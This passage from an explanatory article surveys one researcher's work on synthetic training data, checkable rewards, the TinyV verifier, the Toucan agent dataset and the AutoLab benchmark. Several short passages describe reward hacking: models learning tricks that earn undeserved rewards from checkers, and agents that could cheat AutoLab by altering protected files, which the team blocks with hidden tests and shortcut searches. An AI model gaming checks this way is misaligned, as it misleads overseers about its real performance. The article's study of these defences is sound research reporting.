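Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's responses. $L$ is the base model's average loss on those responses, which is higher when the base model finds the text less predictable. The constant $\beta$, which they set to 3, controls how much the loss lowers the adjusted reward. If one teacher's responses have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have 9 and 0.8, their adjusted rewards are 10/4 = 2.50 and 9/3.4 = 2.65, so the second teacher ranks higher despite its lower reward.

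The adjustment does little to improve how well the reward predicts the ranking of teachers. Xu and colleagues compared the predicted ranking with the actual one, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. Across the five base models, the correlation averaged 0.889 with the adjusted reward and 0.871 with the reward alone. They reported that the adjustment still helped with a weaker reward model, but in their figures the average was slightly lower with the adjustment (0.798) than without it (0.804).

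The study did not cover mathematics or complex reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), with Xu as third author, addressed this gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long solutions, with much checking and backtracking, to training on short ones. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for some of the Qwen2.5 models.

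| Model trained | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long solutions hurt the models with up to 3 billion parameters and helped the larger ones. The large teacher was clearly worse only for the smallest model and clearly better for those with 7 billion parameters or more, so in mathematics a stronger teacher usually helps unless the student is very small. Li and colleagues also found that mixing long and short solutions can help small models. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

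### Use by other projects

On his home page, Xu names six projects that use Magpie, including SmolLM, DeepSeek-VL and Skywork-Reward. The SmolLM and Skywork teams confirm this in their papers. *SmolLM2* (2025), on a small open model from the company Hugging Face, describes using Magpie's method with Llama-3.1-405B to generate a million three-turn conversations. Training on these gave better results than training on Magpie-Pro on most benchmarks. The team used a larger teacher model but also changed the prompts and the filtering, so the improvement may not be due to the teacher's size.

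In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used Magpie's preference data to train reward models. Of their 81,973 pairs of better and worse responses, 59,539 came from Magpie datasets. They wanted to favour data from stronger models, but the reward model they used for selection often gave higher scores to responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They attributed this to bias in the scoring and subtracted points from the smaller model's scores.

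A later comparison gives little support to that preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested popular preference datasets one by one. The Magpie dataset from the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.8, and the two from 70-billion-parameter models averaged 66.2 and 67.0. The company Argilla's dataset, made with the 405-billion-parameter Llama, averaged only 55.5, though differences in how Argilla built it may explain the gap. UltraFeedback, an older dataset, scored higher than all four, at 68.8.

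Some researchers use only Magpie's labelling tools. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used them to label other people's datasets by quality, difficulty and subject. Others have adapted Magpie's method for writing requests. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) used it to produce programming tasks for a code model, and *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) gave a model a picture in place of the missing message, so the model wrote a question about the picture and then answered it.

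## Checkable training data, AI agents and the start-up

Magpie's filters do not check whether an answer is correct. In 2025 Xu and his co-authors turned to tasks that allow some automatic check, such as running code against tests, comparing a result with an answer key or recording what a real tool returns. This work is based on the view that models improve when their outputs can be checked, and that researchers should therefore build training data and benchmarks around checks.

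Dataset builders can use such checks to decide which examples to throw away. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### Programming questions with tests

As an intern at Microsoft, Xu worked on *KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 447,000 programming questions. Each question has a solution and a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs.

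The questions come from twelve sources. For easy questions, the team extended Magpie by starting the user's message with words such as "Write a Python function that" and letting a coding model finish it. For harder ones, the team gave GPT-4o problems from programming contests and had it write new ones of similar difficulty. The team based other questions on well-known algorithms or the manuals of popular Python libraries.

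GPT-4o then wrote a solution and tests for each question, and a program ran the tests. A question stayed in the dataset only if the solution passed and the tests reached every branch of the code. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each question, because dropping every question that failed at first would have left mostly easy ones. It rewrote the tests on each new attempt too, since a faulty test can reject a correct solution. This left 279,000 questions, and the team made the other 168,000 by rewording questions as unfinished functions for a model to complete.

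The same model writes the solution and the tests, so it could misread a question and make the same mistake in both. The team checked for such errors using questions that already had trusted tests. GPT-4o's solutions to 80 of 90 simple questions passed its own tests, and 78 of those were correct. On 381 harder questions, 190 solutions passed, and 189 of those were correct. Solutions that pass are therefore nearly always correct, but the process lost about half of the harder questions.

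This result does not show whether the tests would catch another model's mistakes, which matters when the tests determine the reward in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. *CodeScaler* (2026) rates the checking behind another synthetic dataset, rStar-Coder, as more robust than KodCode's, but notes that rStar-Coder's method tends to lose the most demanding tests.

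Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 18,000 hard KodCode questions, with answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had written and that had passed the tests. They also trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 KodCode questions, rewarding only programs that passed every test. The table shows each model's average score on five benchmarks and its score on the hardest problems in one of them, LiveCodeBench.

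| Model and training | Average before | Average after | Hardest problems before | Hardest problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuning | 59.25 | 61.26 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reinforcement learning | 52.32 | 53.99 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, reinforcement learning | 47.63 | 50.30 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

All three averages rose by about two points, while scores on the hardest problems fell slightly. The team thinks KodCode has too few very hard contest problems. Its filter probably contributes, because all ten attempts failed more often on questions modelled on contests than on others. Fine-tuning on 50,000 questions of mixed difficulty gave an average of 61.22, no better than fine-tuning on the 18,000 hard ones.

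According to Xu's home page, the developers of the Kimi K2 model used KodCode. For *SecPI* (2026), researchers selected 1,327 security-related questions from it to train models to write safer code. *SecPI* gives the size of KodCode's public release as 487,000 questions, somewhat more than the KodCode paper does.

### Correct answers marked wrong

In mathematics, a program usually checks a model's final answer against an answer key using fixed rules. It may fail to match $1 < x < 3$ with the interval $(1, 3)$, even though they mean the same thing. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and trained a small model to catch the errors.

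They had a reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models reviewed these, and the team counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. The main causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer and differences in formatting or notation. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 38% as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers, so the wrongly rejected ones made up less than 9% of the total.

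The problem was worse during training on hard questions, where the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. To see why this matters, consider how the training method, GRPO, uses the rewards. The model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the method then calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

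where std is the standard deviation. A positive $A_i$ makes that attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a value of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. But if the checker rejects the correct attempt too, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for half of the questions, while the language models found none for only 35%.

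TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker has rejected, and can reverse the rejection. It added about 6% to the cost of training. The table compares models trained with and without it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
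| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 10%" is the ten-point rise on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the team built with hard-to-check answers. They also trained on questions where the rule-based checker had made mistakes. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Those gains may be underestimates, because a rule-based checker marked these benchmarks and could have missed correct answers. Even so, the evidence that TinyV helps is much stronger for answers in awkward forms than for mathematics in general.

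Datasets built around easily checked answers can also leave models weak on problems that are hard to check. The team trained the first model on questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers, which a program can check reliably. It scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the model trained on questions with hard-to-check answers using the faulty checker.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* supports the focus on wrongly rejected answers. In its experiments on two small models, rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones, and extra computing power did not make up for the errors. However, Gupta and Joshi review coding experiments in which accepting wrong answers did more harm.

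TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, and some of those will be mistaken. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training down. But if a model finds a phrase or format that reliably earns undeserved rewards, training reinforces the trick and real performance can collapse. Language-model checkers are often vulnerable to such tricks. Nothing in the scores above suggests that this happened with TinyV, though longer training would give a model more chances to find one. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of four of them, found a fault that lets some wrong answers through when the numbers are large enough.

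Researchers can also use answer keys to find out what a model loses during training. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared finished models with copies saved earlier in training. On average, an earlier copy had solved more than 20% of the problems that the finished model got wrong. Drawing answers from several saved copies raised the chance that at least one was right by 4 to 19 percentage points, though a user without an answer key still has to work out which answer is right.

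### Agents working with real tools

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and reading the results. Developers can train one on trajectories, which are records of a task, the tool calls, the results and the final reply. Many earlier public datasets were small or contained tool responses made up by a language model. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) recorded 1.5 million trajectories from agents using real tools. Xu worked on the dataset as an intern at IBM in summer 2025, according to IBM Research's article *Toucan*, which names Rameswar Panda as the team's leader.

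The tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside services. The team found about 2,800 servers and kept the 871 that agents could reach over the internet without a password or key. After testing, 495 servers remained, offering more than 2,000 tools. Five models wrote tasks for these tools, one of the five also rated the tasks, and three models then carried them out.

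The team used fixed rules to remove trajectories with no tool calls or with failed ones, and to measure whether the agent had used the expected tools in the expected order. These rules did not check whether the final reply was right, so the team had a language model rate how completely each trajectory met the request. Toucan's check on correctness is therefore weaker than KodCode's. Removing trajectories with failed calls may also leave an agent with few examples of how to recover when a tool breaks.

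The team added conversations with follow-up requests, and tasks that the available tools could not solve, so that models would learn to recognise such tasks. They then fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 119,300 of the best examples and tested them mainly on BFCL V3, a benchmark of tool use.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.10% | 58.26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.69% | 65.09% |
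| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.73% | 70.45% |

The largest model scored just above OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5-Preview, which scored 70.32%. The largest model improved most in conversations with several turns, from 26.38% to 46.50%. Gains were smaller on τ-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on that test rose from 38.76% to 42.33%.

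The mix of examples mattered as well as the number. Training the 14-billion-parameter model only on single requests improved its BFCL score but lowered the score on τ-bench's shop tasks from 44.46% to 36.95%. With all the additions, including the longer conversations, the shop score reached 48.48%.

Toucan lacks some widely used services, such as Notion and GitHub, because the team left out servers that need an account or key. A later dataset, *MCP-Flow* (2026), covers more than twice as many servers (1,166) but has only 6,439 trajectories.

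### Hours-long tasks

In June 2026 Xu and his co-authors applied the same idea to measuring agents. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 tasks. In each, an agent starts with a correct but slow or weak solution and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up basic software, such as sorting and compression, ten are puzzles, seven involve developing AI models, and four involve programs for graphics chips.

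A program scores the result. On tasks where improvements can be very large, such as making code faster, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\log(m_B / m)}{\log(m_B / m_R)}$$

where $m_B$ is the running time at the start, $m_R$ is the time of a solution by a human expert and $m$ is the agent's time. The program limits scores to between 0 and 1. Matching the expert gives 0.5. In one task the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds over 44 rounds of changes, which the formula scores at about 0.93.

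An agent could also raise its score by cheating, so the team hid the final tests and gave a zero to any agent that altered protected files. While designing the tasks, they also had another agent look for shortcuts, and they fixed or removed any task it could cheat on.

The team ran 17 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 led in all four categories with an average score of 0.68, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50 and the open model Kimi K2.6 at 0.46. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.36. This ranking is from June 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

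Persistence predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt did. The best agents kept measuring their work and changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per task, and Gemini took 12. Weaker agents often misjudged the time, either stopping with hours left or running out of time before submitting anything.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one harness and 0.64 with another that told it to keep improving its solution. GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower with the second harness than with the standard one, even though the team had blamed its low ranking on stopping early. The team suggests that a model good at solving problems in one pass has less to gain from trial and error.

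Xu's home page also lists VAB, a benchmark he led that tests how well leading models judge visual artistic quality.

### The start-up

In June 2026 Xu wrote on his home page that he was building a start-up "as the foundations of ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people). He identified the company only by a bread symbol and said it was hiring researchers and engineers.

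The company is probably Bake AI. The AutoLab paper lists Xu's affiliations as the University of Washington and Bake AI, and the company's research arm listed him as a member in July. Xu's GitHub profile shows the same bread symbol with the status "Baking..." and features Crust, which BakeLens describes as open-source security infrastructure for AI agents. Bake AI's site announces Crust, lists BakeLens as a product and includes Toucan in the company's research. The site lists no founders or investors, and none of these sources gives Xu's title or identifies him as a founder.

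Bake AI's products are closely related to Xu's recent papers. The company offers tools for finding out why agents fail, reinforcement learning environments and training data from human experts, and advertises benchmarks that "AI Can't Game". Its site lists *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, a paper on agent safety that Xu co-wrote.

Xu lists safety among his research interests on his home page, with SafeDecoding as one example, and says he aims to lay foundations for superintelligence. He does not explain there how the two relate. The main results of KodCode, TinyV, Toucan and AutoLab are about model capability, and their benchmarks do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Crust and the guardrail paper directly address agent safety.
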